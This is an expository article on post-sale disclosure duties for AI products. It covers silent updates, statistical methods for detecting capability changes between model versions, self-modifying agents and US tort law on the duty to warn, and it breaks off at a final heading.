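# Duties to disclose capabilities that AI products gain after purchase

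## How a product gains abilities after it is sold

Products that contain artificial intelligence often change after people buy them. A maker can send new software to a speaker or a car, replace the model behind a chatbot, or let other companies add tools, and the product can then do things it could not do when it was sold. A duty to disclose such a change is an obligation to tell the owner, a business customer, a regulator or sometimes a bystander about it. Some of these duties are law, some are commitments companies have made voluntarily, and many are only proposals. A capability here means something a product can do when asked or triggered, even if it has never done it. A capability change is a gain, loss or alteration of a capability after purchase.

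In a hypothetical case, a woman buys a doorbell camera described on its box as detecting movement and recording video. She is comfortable with that, and she tells the babysitter that the camera only films. Two years later, the maker sends the camera new software over her home network (an over-the-air update), and the camera can now match visitors' faces against a list of names. The description on the box was true when she read it, but the update has made it false, and she and the babysitter are both still relying on it.

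The maker may not have planned the feature when it printed the box, so a fuller description there would not have helped. Only a later message could have corrected the misunderstanding. It is not obvious who owed her that message, or whether anyone owed the babysitter one.

This case closely resembles a real one. *Introducing Familiar Faces* (Ring, 2025), a post by Amazon's doorbell-camera company, describes a feature that lets camera owners store up to 50 faces and receive alerts such as "Mom at Front Door". Ring left the feature off by default and promised an in-app notice to subscribers with an eligible camera. In the post, Ring did not mention telling the people whose faces the camera would scan. *Amazon sued over Ring facial recognition technology* (Miller, 2026) reports that a Virginia man sued Amazon in June 2026, alleging that the feature gathers and stores people's data without their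 consent.

### Five routes to a new ability

The most familiar route is an update that adds a function or switches on dormant hardware. Apple's HomePod mini speaker had a temperature and humidity sensor from launch, but Apple left it off. A Bloomberg reporter described the sensor in 2021 and the repair firm iFixit confirmed it, according to MacRumors' *New HomePod and HomePod Mini Now Feature Temperature and Humidity Sensing* (2023), but owners could use it only after an update in early 2023.

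The maker knows of this kind of change first because it writes the update. It can also reach every device directly, but it does not always explain the change well. Apple's *About Software Updates for HomePod* plainly lists the new sensing in its entry for version 16.3, but eight of its eleven entries from version 18 to version 26.1 consist of a single sentence: "This update includes performance and stability improvements." Those versions may have changed nothing else, but an owner has no way to tell. A silent update is one that the maker sends without telling the user, or describes so vaguely that the user cannot tell what changed.

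The company whose brand is on a product is also not always the one that knows about its new abilities. Walmart sells cameras under its own Onn brand, but their face recognition runs through Google's home platform and requires a paid Google subscription. When users found in August 2026 that the feature did not work on Onn cameras, Google promised to fix it, as Schenck (2026) reported in *Familiar face detection is broken on Walmart Onn cameras*. A company that can fix a feature can presumably extend it too, and Walmart might not learn of the change before its customers do.

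When a service runs on the vendor's servers, the vendor can replace the model without sending anything new to the user's device. For example, developers can build on the model name "chat-latest", which points to the latest model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) records that OpenAI put a newer model behind that name on 7 October 2026. Abilities can also change under a name that normally refers to the same model. On 25 September, OpenAI fixed a fault in how GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, both released three days earlier, took in images. The models kept their names but got better at visual tasks, including operating a computer. OpenAI advised developers whose products use images to rerun their evaluations.

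Here too, the vendor knows about the change first, but it may tell developers and not consumers. Google promises developers two weeks' notice by email before it changes the model behind one of its own "latest" names. When it updated Gemini 2.5 Pro in May 2025, its consumer app gave no sign of the change (9to5Google, 2025). Someone who talks to a shop's assistant built on such a model depends on the shop to pass on the vendor's notice.

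A model can also do more, without itself changing, once someone connects it to a new tool. An AI agent, a system that can use tools to take actions as well as produce text, can send email only if it has an email tool. Chatbot vendors let outside companies supply bundles of tools, called connectors or apps, which those companies can expand later. In April 2026, the Box, Linear and Dropbox apps in ChatGPT gained new actions, some of which could alter a user's files or records. OpenAI published *Updated Box, Notion, Linear, and Dropbox apps* the day after the rollout, asking workspace administrators to review what access the apps now had.

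The outside developer is usually the first to know of these changes. To add a tool to a listed connector for Claude, Anthropic's assistant, a developer updates its own server and does not resubmit the connector. A reviewer has to approve edits to the tool names on the public listing, but checks only the listing. Anthropic is stricter with plugins, which are packages of files. Each new version goes through the same validation and security scan as the original. Either the developer or the chatbot vendor could tell the user about a change, and each can easily assume that the other will.

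The security firm PromptArmor tracked 2,517 live connectors from mid-May to the end of June 2026 for *Claude and ChatGPT Connectors Change Every 9 Minutes*. It found changes in 931 of them (37%) and counted 1,686 new tools. Dropbox's connector, for example, went from 8 tools to 24. PromptArmor says users were rarely notified of such changes or asked for consent again, but it sells connector monitoring and so has a reason to make the numbers look alarming. Many of the changes it lists are small, such as 1,127 reworded tool descriptions, though rewording a description can alter when a model uses the tool. The most important change for disclosure affected only 21 connectors, which could previously only read data and gained tools that create, edit or delete it. Users who had approved read-only access to their data now had a connector that could change it.

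Some products change through use. A Ring camera can recognise a neighbour after the owner labels the neighbour's face, and since version 17.4 of the HomePod software Siri has been able to learn which music service a person prefers. In these mild examples, the user takes part in the change. Ring knows that its cameras can learn faces, and the owner knows which neighbours her camera can now name. A self-modifying system goes further by altering its own weights (the numbers that training sets inside a model), code, stored memory or set of tools. An agent might write a script for a task it used to fail at and save it for reuse. People might not know about that change until somebody reads the logs, and the system may be the only party able to report it at once.

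Finally, a product can gain abilities without being changed. A latent capability is an ability present at sale that nobody had found, switched on or announced. For example, a pupil might discover that a homework assistant can solve problems its maker had listed as too hard if it is told to write out its reasoning before it answers. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, reviewed techniques that improve a finished model, including prompting methods, tool use and scaffolding (ordinary software that calls a model repeatedly and steers it). They expressed each gain as the increase in training computing power that would have produced the same improvement. Most techniques were equivalent to more than five times as much computing power, and some to more than twenty times.

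Those estimates date from 2023 and cover light retraining and new tools as well as better prompts, so only part of the gain comes from abilities already hidden in the unaltered product. Davidson and colleagues warned that governance is difficult because a wide range of people can make such improvements, and that difficulty also applies to hidden abilities. A customer or a security researcher may be the first to discover one. The vendor, which is best able to reach all the users, may be among the last to know unless it keeps testing a product it has not altered.

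### Capability, behaviour, risk and permission

Arguments about new features often conflate capability, behaviour, risk and permission. A capability is something the product can do, such as the hypothetical doorbell's ability to recognise faces. Behaviour is what the product does on a given occasion, such as scanning the postman. Risk is the likelihood and severity of harm that could follow. For example, a wrong name in an alert could lead the owner to open the door to a stranger. Permission is what the owner's settings, an administrator or the law allow the doorbell to do.

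A product can gain a capability without gaining permission to use it. When administrators of ChatGPT's enterprise and education versions pull in an app's new actions, OpenAI's *Connecting custom MCP servers in ChatGPT* explains, the actions are deselected until an administrator allows them. OpenAI describes the outside provider's approval, the scope of access to the user's data and ChatGPT's own action settings as "separate checks". A capability can also affect people who gave no permission. EFF, the American digital-rights group, pointed out before the feature launched that even if a Ring camera's owner labels only a few friends, the system has to run face recognition on everyone who steps in front of the camera to find them.

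Different laws apply to a product's abilities and to its behaviour. Claims under biometric-privacy law tend to depend on behaviour, because the wrong is collecting somebody's face data without consent. *Amazon and Ring seek dismissal of Familiar Faces biometric privacy lawsuit* (Kimery, 2026) reports that the companies asked a court in September 2026 to dismiss a suit over Familiar Faces, partly because the plaintiffs had not shown that the system processed their own faces. On that argument, a passer-by has no claim merely because a camera can recognise people.

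The law on warnings does not require a maker to tell buyers about a new capability that endangers nobody, even if they would like to know. Medical-device law can apply to a product because of what it can do and what its maker intends it for. In September 2024 the American regulator, the FDA, authorised Apple software that lets compatible AirPods Pro headphones serve as a hearing aid for adults with mild to moderate hearing loss, after a clinical study with 118 subjects. The new function brought the headphones under rules that had not previously applied to them. The law may also require consent for the use of a new capability. Ring's announcement advised customers to check for themselves whether local law required them to obtain consent before turning the feature on.

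### The five parts of a disclosure duty

Every duty to disclose, whether a statute imposes it or a company volunteers it, can usefully be divided into the same five parts. The trigger is the event that activates the duty. The content is the information the notice must include. The recipient is the person who must get it. The timing is whether the notice comes before, with or after the change, and how long before or after. The sanction is the consequence if the responsible party doesn't give notice. Google's promise to developers and Ring's promise to subscribers divide into these parts as follows.

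| Part | Google's "latest" model names | Ring's Familiar Faces |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Google is about to change the model behind the name | The feature becomes available to the customer |
| Content | The coming change of version | The availability of the feature |
| Recipient | Developers, by email | Premium subscribers with an eligible camera, in the app |
| Timing | Two weeks before the change | When the feature becomes available |
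| Sanction | None stated | None stated |

A company can send a required notice on time and still tell people too little. If it announces only that a camera now recognises familiar faces, owners don't learn how often the camera gets them wrong. Ring lists some of the limits on a support page. Its 2K and 4K cameras recognise people up to about 9 to 13 feet away and its 1080p cameras at around 6 feet, and masks, sunglasses or poor light make mistakes more likely. An owner who decides whether to open the door based on a name in an alert needs those facts at least as much as the announcement.

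### Four bodies of law

Tort law lets people recover money from whoever wrongfully harmed them. In the United States, it can include a post-sale duty to warn, which requires a seller to warn of a danger it discovers, or should discover, after the sale. Consumer-protection law forbids businesses from misleading their customers, and it can treat a material omission, which is the failure to disclose a fact likely to affect a consumer's choice, as deception. Contract law holds the parties to their promises to each other, including the seller's description of the product and any terms about later changes. Product-safety law sets conditions that a product must meet before and after it goes on sale, and lets regulators demand notices, repairs or recalls.

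American courts have been reluctant to treat standalone software as a product, according to *AI in health care pushes courts to redefine liability frameworks*, a survey of health-care AI by the law firm Hogan Lovells. In early cases, judges have tried to apply doctrines made for products that don't change after sale to systems that keep changing, and the firm found little case law and no clear framework for claims against AI developers. A contract can also reduce the duties that tort law would otherwise impose. In *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems*, a software licence left the clinic with final responsibility for reading scans and making diagnoses, and the court held that the developer owed no duty of care on those matters.

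Consumer-protection agencies have dealt more directly with makers' failure to tell customers about software, though often with failures before the sale. Staff of the FTC, the American consumer-protection agency, looked at a sample of smart devices and could not find out how long makers would keep supporting 124 of them, two-thirds of the sample. They warned that failing to tell buyers this could in some circumstances breach warranty law or the FTC Act, the general federal ban on unfair and deceptive practices. The harder cases involved features that customers learned about only after they had paid, such as the unlisted microphone in Google's Nest Secure alarm and the viewing trackers in Vizio's televisions.

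No single general duty covers disclosure of the abilities a product gains after sale. What a maker must disclose, and to whom, depends on the kind of product, the kind of change, the harm that might follow and the country. The owner of the hypothetical camera could at least argue about what the purchase and the words on the box promised. The babysitter has no contract with the maker, so she would have to rely on privacy law, or on tort law if the camera's new ability harmed her.

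## How a capability change is detected

A vendor can disclose a change only if somebody has noticed it. This is easy for the hypothetical doorbell, because the company wrote the face-matching software itself. It is harder when a vendor puts a new language model behind a product, or when an agent saves a tool it wrote during a task. Nobody can reliably identify the new abilities by inspecting the weights or the code, so somebody has to test the old and new versions and compare the results.

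### Comparing two versions

The vendor first specifies exactly what it is comparing. A name like "chat-latest" is not enough, because it may point to a different model next week. The vendor needs a saved copy of each model and a record of everything else that can affect an answer, such as standing instructions, tools, stored memory, the randomness setting and the limit on how long the system may work. If any of these conditions differs between the two test runs, that difference alone could account for a change in the score.

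Testers then give both versions the same tasks under the same conditions, preferably several times, because a language model can answer the same question differently on each attempt. It also helps to compare repeated runs of the same version. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) gave an opinion survey to the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and found that 27% of the opinions changed. Only 2.8% differed between two runs of the March version and 7.0% between two runs of the June version, so randomness explains only a small part of the 27%.

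Next, the vendor runs a statistical test to check whether the difference in scores could be due to chance. Finally, it looks for abilities that its tasks don't cover, which no statistical test can detect.

### How many tasks a comparison needs

Suppose a homework assistant solves 60% of a certain kind of problem before an update and 65% after it. By convention, a vendor testing for this change accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed (the significance level) and asks for an 80% chance of catching a real change of this size (the power). These two choices give the values 1.96 and 0.84 used in the formulas below.

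If each version gets its own random set of problems, the number needed per version is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ is the old success rate and p₂ the new one. With 0.60 and 0.65 this gives

n = 7.84 × (0.24 + 0.2275) ÷ 0.05² ≈ 1,470

The vendor can do much better by giving both versions the same problems. Say that 10% of the problems turn from fail to pass and 5% turn from pass to fail. Write d for the share of problems on which the versions differ (0.15) and δ for the net gain (0.05). The number of problems is now

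n = [1.96 × √d + 0.84 × √(d − δ²)]² ÷ δ²

n = [1.96 × √0.15 + 0.84 × √0.1475]² ÷ 0.05² ≈ 470

Medical researchers use the same formula when they give two tests to the same patients. *Performance of Malnutrition Universal Screening Tool and Patient-Generated Subjective Global Assessment*, a study of cancer patients in Nairobi, used it to plan a comparison of two screening tools.

The paired comparison needs fewer problems because it ignores the 85% on which the versions agree. Of 470 problems, the vendor should expect about 47 new passes and 23 or 24 new failures, and the standard check, McNemar's test, assesses whether that imbalance is too large to be chance. The choice of variant matters a little, since *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* found that the "exact conditional" form misses noticeably more real differences than the simpler asymptotic one. Pairing helps only if the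 versions mostly succeed and fail on the same problems. If their successes were unrelated, they would differ on 47% of problems, and the second formula would give about 1,470 again.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends comparing two models question by question when both are given the same questions, and asking each question more than once. In an example where the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions, asking every question twice cuts the variance of the score by a third, and asking it four times cuts it by half. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) found that the randomness in a model's answers is typically larger than the randomness in the choice of questions. Averaging several answers to each question can reveal differences several times smaller than those detectable from single answers.

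Turning down a model's randomness setting gives steadier answers, but Miller warns that it can also shift the score. Chen and colleagues had turned it down to 0.1, so their figures describe the models at that setting. Ten questions about one passage of text carry less information than ten about separate passages, and allowing for this tripled the standard error on one reading test. A vendor that runs 40 unrelated tests at the 5% level should expect two false alarms even if nothing has changed. When *evalci* (2026) re-analysed a public ranking of models and corrected for the number of comparisons, a third of the gaps between adjacent models were not statistically significant.

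### Abilities the tests miss

A fixed set of tests measures only what somebody thought to include. To look further, a vendor can have one model invent tasks for another. *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration* (Lu, Hu and Clune, 2025) reports that this method found thousands of capabilities in models from several companies, and that human judges largely agreed with its automated scoring.

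Another approach is to compare answers from two versions. In *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026), a model reads about 20 pairs of answers and guesses how the versions differ. A statistical test then checks the guess on a separate set of prompts, to guard against "confirming" a pattern on the same data that suggested it. But such comparisons can find only differences that appear in the answers, as *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) points out, and everyday prompts may not require a specialised skill. A vendor can also compare the models' internals. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) presents this as a way to find "unknown unknowns", and as a first step that needs checking by other means.

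Even on tasks in the test, a low score is weak evidence that an ability is missing, because it shows only that the system failed with that prompt, those tools and that much computing effort. In *Beneath the Surface*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran one agent eight times on 97 banking tasks. It solved 27.4% of them on an average run, but 54.6% at least once. For somebody who can check the answers and try again, the agent's capability is closer to the second figure. A score is therefore usually described as a lower bound on what the system can do.

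The estimates by Davidson and colleagues suggest how far a model can exceed the bound. Besides prompts, tools and scaffolding, their review covered picking the best of several candidate answers and preparing better data for light retraining. To convert a gain into computing power, they looked for a larger model that did as well without the technique. On one set of school maths problems, Google's 62-billion-weight PaLM model improved more from a prompt demonstrating step-by-step reasoning than from growing to 540 billion weights. Both sizes had trained on the same amount of text, so the prompt was equivalent to about a ninefold increase in the computing power used for training.

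The light retraining typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. Running the improved system could take far more computing power than before, and one agent method used about 80 times as much per problem. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments for their main estimates. They took the figures from other papers and did not put high confidence in any single one. The estimated gain from the step-by-step prompt shrank when they redid the calculation with newer models. The gains were also uneven. Toolformer, a model that had learned to use five tools including a translator, did not get significantly better at translation.

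### Did GPT-4 get worse?

Tests can also mislead in the other direction, as happened with the best-known study of a model changing while in use. For the first version of their paper, Chen and colleagues asked the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 whether each of 500 numbers was prime. The June version did far worse, and many users took this as proof that OpenAI had degraded the model.

The original test used 500 numbers, all of them prime. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, tried 500 composite numbers and got the reverse result. The March version almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "composite", usually without doing the division. They concluded that the model's behaviour had changed, but that nothing in the original paper showed a loss of capability. In a talk that October, they added that users needed slightly different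 prompts to draw out the same ability.

Chen and colleagues then revised the test to include 500 primes and 500 composites. GPT-4's accuracy still fell, from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. The revision may not fully answer the criticism, because it used different composites. Narayanan and Kapoor had left out numbers with a factor below 30, but Chen and colleagues drew theirs from all composites between 1,000 and 20,000, most of which are divisible by 2, 3 or 5. A model that checks for easy factors and otherwise guesses "prime" would do well on the revised test even if it couldn't classify harder numbers. The March version may therefore have been worse at identifying primes than its 84% suggests.

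The revised paper traces part of the change to the June version no longer following the prompt's instruction to think step by step. Its responses averaged about four characters, compared with 638 for the March version. Without the instruction, the accuracy gap between the versions was much smaller (59.6% for March and 51.0% for June).

The coding results show most clearly why behaviour should be separated from capability. The share of GPT-4's answers that ran as submitted fell from 52% to 10% because the June version wrapped its code in formatting marks. Once Chen and colleagues stripped out everything that wasn't code, the share that passed rose from 52% in March to 70% in June, so the model had improved at programming even though fewer of its answers ran as submitted. By contrast, the score of a question-answering program built on GPT-4 rose from 1.2% to 37.8%, and at least some of that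 increase came from formatting. In one example the paper describes, the March version had found a correct answer, but the program could not read it.

Narayanan and Kapoor argued that capability should stay largely the same between updates, because models acquire it in their long initial training and later fine-tuning mostly changes behaviour. That was a reasonable description in 2023. It fits today's agents less well because developers now train tool use directly into the weights after the initial training, as *AgentProv* (2026) notes. Narayanan and Kapoor also acknowledged that a business whose software has stopped working gains little from hearing that the model still has the ability. A vendor should at least try several prompts before announcing that a model has gained or lost a capability.

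### Agents that change themselves

In those studies, a company had changed the model. Since 2025, researchers have also measured agents that improve by rewriting the software around a model while its weights stay the same.

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that starts from one simple coding agent with two tools. The agent reads the logs of its own failed tests, proposes a new feature and writes it into its own code. The researchers test the result and add it to an archive if it still runs and can still edit code. Any agent in the archive can be the parent of the next one. After 80 rounds, the best agent had more precise editing tools, made several attempts at a problem and used a model to choose among them.

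In *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), the agent could rewrite the procedure that produces its improvements. In *Agent Plasticity* (Singh, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2026), the agent's basic program stayed the same, but the agent could accumulate tools, written strategies and notes. Between rounds of chess, it studied its training games and revised this collection. The researchers scored the agent on games it could not learn from.

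| Study | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Darwin Gödel Machine* | Fixing faults in Python software (SWE-bench) | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| *Darwin Gödel Machine* | Coding in several languages (Polyglot) | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| *Hyperagents* | Coding in several languages (Polyglot) | 8.4% | 26.7% |
| *Hyperagents* | Predicting which papers a conference accepted | 0% | 71.0% |
| Singh and colleagues | Chess, Claude Fable 5 | 37.5% | 73.3% |
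| Singh and colleagues | Chess, Claude Opus 5 | 25.0% | 66.4% |
| Singh and colleagues | Chess, GPT-5.6 Sol | near 0% | 36.9% |

These gains are large, but not all of the improvement is new ability. *Hyperagents* reports that the zero for predicting acceptances came from answers in the wrong format, so part of that rise came from learning the correct format. The SWE-bench figure is the best score from a long search guided by some of the same tasks, which favours versions that scored well by luck. The Polyglot figures are more reliable because the search did not use most of those tasks. Each chess score before learning is based on only 12 games.

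The Darwin Gödel Machine paper's most useful result for disclosure comes from a test of another model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in both the original agent and the evolved one. The model solved 19.0% of the tasks in the original agent and 59.5% in the evolved one. A vendor that had tested it only in the original agent would have missed about two-thirds of the tasks it could solve.

Other experiments found much less improvement. Several of the models in the chess study stayed flat or got worse with the same opportunities to learn. In the board game Go, Claude Opus 5 improved substantially until the last round, when it made a faulty tool that ruined its play. In *RecurSciBench* (2026), the performance of 24 self-modified versions of scientific agents changed by between −3.34% and +2.62% on test tasks, and half of the changes were losses. *SkillEvolBench* (Lei, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tested ten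 model configurations on 180 office and engineering tasks. Skills that the agents wrote from experience often helped on the tasks they came from, but helped less consistently on harder, related ones. Raw records of past attempts often worked better than the skills.

A rising average score can also hide losses. Wang and colleagues compared 16 self-modified agents with their originals, and every modified agent passed some tasks its original had failed but failed others its original had passed. One agent's average rose by 5.2 points while it lost ten tasks. Some of these differences would appear even if an unchanged agent were tested twice. An agent with a one-in-ten chance of passing a task on each try will pass at least once in eight tries only 57% of the time. Still, a notice that gave only the average would omit losses that an owner who relied on those tasks would want to know about.

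The order in which an agent does its tasks can also affect its abilities. *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) re-tested agents that learn by keeping written notes. When the tasks were shuffled, an expected gain of 1.5% became a loss of 4.5%. If that holds for products, two customers could buy the same agent, give it the same work in a different order and end up with agents that have different abilities. A single before-and-after test by the vendor would not describe both agents.

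### What vendors can know and what outsiders can see

A vendor knows what it changed and what its own tests found. If it has kept both versions, it can compare them further and calculate in advance how many test problems it needs, such as 470 for a five-point rise. This will matter wherever a legal duty depends on what a seller should have known as well as what it knew. No vendor can test every prompt and every tool that a customer might connect, but it can test techniques that are already public. A vendor that doesn't test step-by-step prompting has little excuse for missing the abilities it reveals. For abilities that nobody has found yet, Davidson and colleagues suggested a "safety buffer", meaning that protective measures start at a lower level of measured capability than the one thought dangerous.

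How much a vendor can discover about changes in a self-modifying agent depends on the records available. The Darwin Gödel Machine's archive keeps the full history of changes, so a reviewer can trace a new ability back to the edit that produced it. *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026) freezes an agent's memory and skills at successive points and tests each frozen copy, which shows roughly when an ability appeared and whether it lasted. A vendor could do the same with its customers' agents if it stored such copies. If an agent's notes and tools exist only on a customer's machine, the vendor may not see them unless the system reports them.

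Outsiders have less information, but they can often tell that a model has changed. *You've Changed* (2025) compares features of a model's writing over time. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) presents a method that finds prompts on which tiny changes to the model produce very different outputs, then sends those prompts repeatedly to check for a shift. The method needs only the model's ordinary output and costs a thirtieth as much as the next best method of its kind. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes how researchers tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same model name and found that the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

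Detecting that a model has changed does not show what it gained. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) presents a test designed to detect compression, light retraining, hidden extra instructions or complete replacement of the model, and some of these changes might add no ability. The test also requires a reference copy of the model that the auditor can run, which outsiders don't have for a closed product. The auditor has to make its prompts look like ordinary traffic, or a dishonest provider could recognise them and send them to the model it claims to be selling.

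To show that a capability is new, an outsider needs access to the old version. Chen and colleagues could make their comparison because OpenAI still offered both dated versions of GPT-4, but Narayanan and Kapoor noted that the company kept such versions for only a few months. Once a version is withdrawn, an outsider can still repeat old questions and compare the new answers with saved ones. But if someone later discovers a surprising ability, nobody outside the company can check whether the retired model had it too.

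## The duty to warn after sale in American tort law

Whether a vendor must pay for failing to warn often depends on what it knew or could have learned by testing. If the doorbell maker learns in March that a new feature is dangerous, says nothing, and the feature injures a visitor in May, her lawyers will want to know what the maker did in the meantime. Liability also depends on the state, because judges have developed most of this law state by state. Many of them start from the Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability, a 1998 summary of the law by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and professors. A Restatement is not binding until a court adopts it.

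### Warnings owed at the sale

The ordinary duty to warn concerns the product as it was when the seller supplied it. Under section 2 of the Restatement (Third), a product can be defective "at the time of sale or distribution" if the seller left out a reasonable warning that would have reduced a foreseeable risk, and the omission left the product not reasonably safe (Steenson, 1998, *A Comparative Analysis of Minnesota Products Liability Law and the Restatement (Third)*).

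Some states limit this duty to dangers that the maker could have found. In Massachusetts, a maker is not liable under the implied warranty (the promise of basic fitness that the law reads into a sale) for risks that it could not reasonably have foreseen or discovered by reasonable testing before marketing the product. The state's Supreme Judicial Court restated that rule in *John A. Lewis vs. Ariens Company* (2001) and holds makers to the knowledge of an expert in their field.

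Under this rule, a claim over a latent capability depends on what reasonable testing by the maker would have revealed. If a well-known prompt leads an AI chemistry tutor to explain how to make a poisonous gas, a judge could well find that reasonable testing would have exposed the danger, and an injured pupil would have an ordinary claim. That claim probably fails if the ability appears only with a technique invented two years after the sale.

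The doorbell's owner has no ordinary claim based on the original sale either, because the camera did not need to come with a warning about an ability it did not yet have.

### From failing brakes to section 10

American courts began to recognize a duty to warn after sale in 1959 with *Comstock v. General Motors*, a Michigan case. Soon after selling its 1953 Buicks, General Motors learned that their power brakes could fail. It arranged for dealers to repair the cars that came in, but it did not warn the owners. One of the cars rolled into a mechanic at a dealer's garage and crushed his leg. The court reasoned that a maker who learns of a hidden defect shortly after the sale has the same reasons to warn as a maker who knows of it beforehand.

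In *Cover v. Cohen* (1984), New York's highest court addressed the practical difficulties of warning users after sale. It told judges to consider, among other things, how much harm a failure to warn could cause, how hard the users are to find, how many products the maker has sold, how much attention a notice would get, and whether the person receiving it is reliable or has an interest in ignoring it. The last consideration is relevant to AI products because a shop that runs a chatbot on someone else's model may not want to alarm its customers, so a vendor that tells only the shop may not have done enough.

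Section 10 of the 1998 Restatement drew on decisions like these. It makes a seller liable for harm if a reasonable person in its position would have given a warning after the sale, and the seller did not. A reasonable person would warn when four conditions hold:

- The seller knows of a substantial risk of injury or property damage, or ought to know of it.
- The seller can identify the people who need the warning, and has reason to think that they don't know about the danger.
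- A warning can get through to those people, and they can do something about it.
- The danger is serious enough to be worth the trouble of warning.

Most states now recognise some duty to warn after sale, according to *Warning* (Lens, 2014), though not all of them have adopted section 10. Illinois rejects the duty, as the product-liability blogger Bexis (2024) notes, and a federal appeals court predicted in 1998 that Nebraska would too. New Hampshire's highest court had not decided the question by 2012, when the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire predicted in *Jenks v. NH Motor Speedway* that the state would follow section 10. Two owners of the same connected product who are injured in the same way by the same update could therefore have different rights if they live in different states.

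### A cultivator, a snow blower and a ventilator

In May 1993, the folded wing of a borrowed cultivator fell on Leo Lovick, an Iowa farmer, and severely injured him. A linkage had broken, and he had pulled out the pin that was the only thing still holding the wing up. The manufacturer, Wil-Rich, had received nine reports of similar accidents, beginning in 1983. It began putting a new warning label on newly made machines in 1988 but did not start a campaign to warn existing owners until 1994. A competitor, Deere & Company, had begun tracking down owners of its similar cultivators in 1983.

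The jury in *Leo Lovick and Marlys Lovick vs. Wil-Rich* awarded more than $2 million, including $500,000 in punitive damages. On appeal in 1999, the Iowa Supreme Court agreed that makers owe a duty to warn after the sale. The Iowa Legislature had already assumed this in a statute that preserves the duty to warn about dangers a seller learns of later. But the court ordered a new trial because the trial judge had given the jury much the same instruction as it would get for a warning at the point of sale. Finding the current owner of a machine sold in 1981 is much harder than labeling one in the factory, and the court wanted the jury to take that into account by considering all four conditions in section 10.

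Ariens sold a snow blower in 1966, and John Lewis bought it second-hand in 1982. In 1988 he slipped while clearing his driveway, his hand went into the discharge chute, and he lost four fingers. Studies from 1971 and 1975 had described such accidents and recommended warnings. The trial judge held that Ariens should have passed on the studies' findings, and doubled Lewis's damages to $410,000 under the state's consumer-protection statute.

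The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court adopted section 10 but reversed the award. Lewis was one of a group of later buyers too large and scattered for the maker to identify. A warning in the 1970s would not have reached him, because he did not yet own the machine. The court did not limit the duty to original buyers. The duty depends on whether the seller can find the person to be warned and whether that person can reduce the risk.

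McMillan Electric, the seller in the Minnesota case, knew of the danger but did not know who was at risk. It made motors for home ventilators. Nutech built the ventilators, and Honeywell distributed around 18,000 of them in the United States under its own name. One caught fire in 2012 and badly damaged a house, after about ten earlier fires in ventilators with McMillan motors. The homeowners' insurer sued.

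In *Great N. Ins. Co. v. Honeywell Int'l, Inc.* (2018), the Minnesota Supreme Court adopted section 10 and held that a plaintiff must prove all four conditions. McMillan, which made the motor, knew of the fires and conceded that the damage was serious. But its only customer was Nutech, and it had no records of who owned the ventilators, so it had no duty to warn the owners. The insurer could still pursue its ordinary claims about the motor.

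The Minnesota judges also explained why they preferred section 10 to a looser test that federal courts had been using. That test counted a maker's earlier voluntary warnings as a reason to impose a duty, which gave makers an incentive to stay silent. Similarly, if release notes counted as evidence that AI vendors had a legal duty to write them, vendors would tend to write fewer.

### A doorbell that opens the door

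Suppose a second update links the hypothetical doorbell camera to the owner's electric lock, so the door opens for any face on her list. The release note mentions only "improvements to familiar faces". Within weeks, several customers complain that their doors have opened for strangers who look like their relatives.

The maker will know about the new ability, but a duty under section 10 also requires that it knew, or should have known, about the risk. Its own error rates and the complaints would be good evidence of that. In *Jenks*, a man fell from the back of a golf car made by Textron. Three years earlier, a lawyer for the family of someone killed in a similar fall had written to ask Textron to put a warning on the back of its cars. Textron's assistant general counsel asked for more details but apparently did not pass the letter on within the company. The judge let the claim go to trial,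 and a doorbell company that left its complaints unread would probably do no better.

The maker can easily identify the owner because she has an account. Because the release note is vague, the maker can reasonably assume that she doesn't know what the camera can now do. A clearer note might not be enough unless it gave the error rate, because the duty concerns whether she knows about the danger.

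A message in the app would reach the owner within seconds, and she could turn the feature off. The babysitter is harder to protect, because the maker doesn't know her name and she can't change the settings. A warning to the owner, who can reduce the risk for everyone in the house, would probably satisfy Section 10.

The last condition compares the risk with the burden of warning. A burglar walking in through an open door is a serious danger, and sending the message costs almost nothing. On these facts, the case for a warning is strong in any state that follows section 10. A victim would still have to prove that the warning would have made a difference, for example that the owner would have switched the feature off. Wil-Rich argued on appeal that Lovick had not shown that a warning would have prevented his accident.

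The result could change if another company supplied the face-matching model. That supplier might know about the errors but not who owns the cameras, much as McMillan knew about the fires but not whose houses were at risk. It could still warn the doorbell maker. McMillan's customer already knew about the fires and was warning people in Canada. A model supplier whose customer knows nothing would have a weaker defense, especially if it already emails that customer about every new version. The Minnesota Supreme Court noted that one company in a supply chain can behave reasonably while another does not, so a judge would assess each company's conduct separately.

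### Whether a live connection changes the answer

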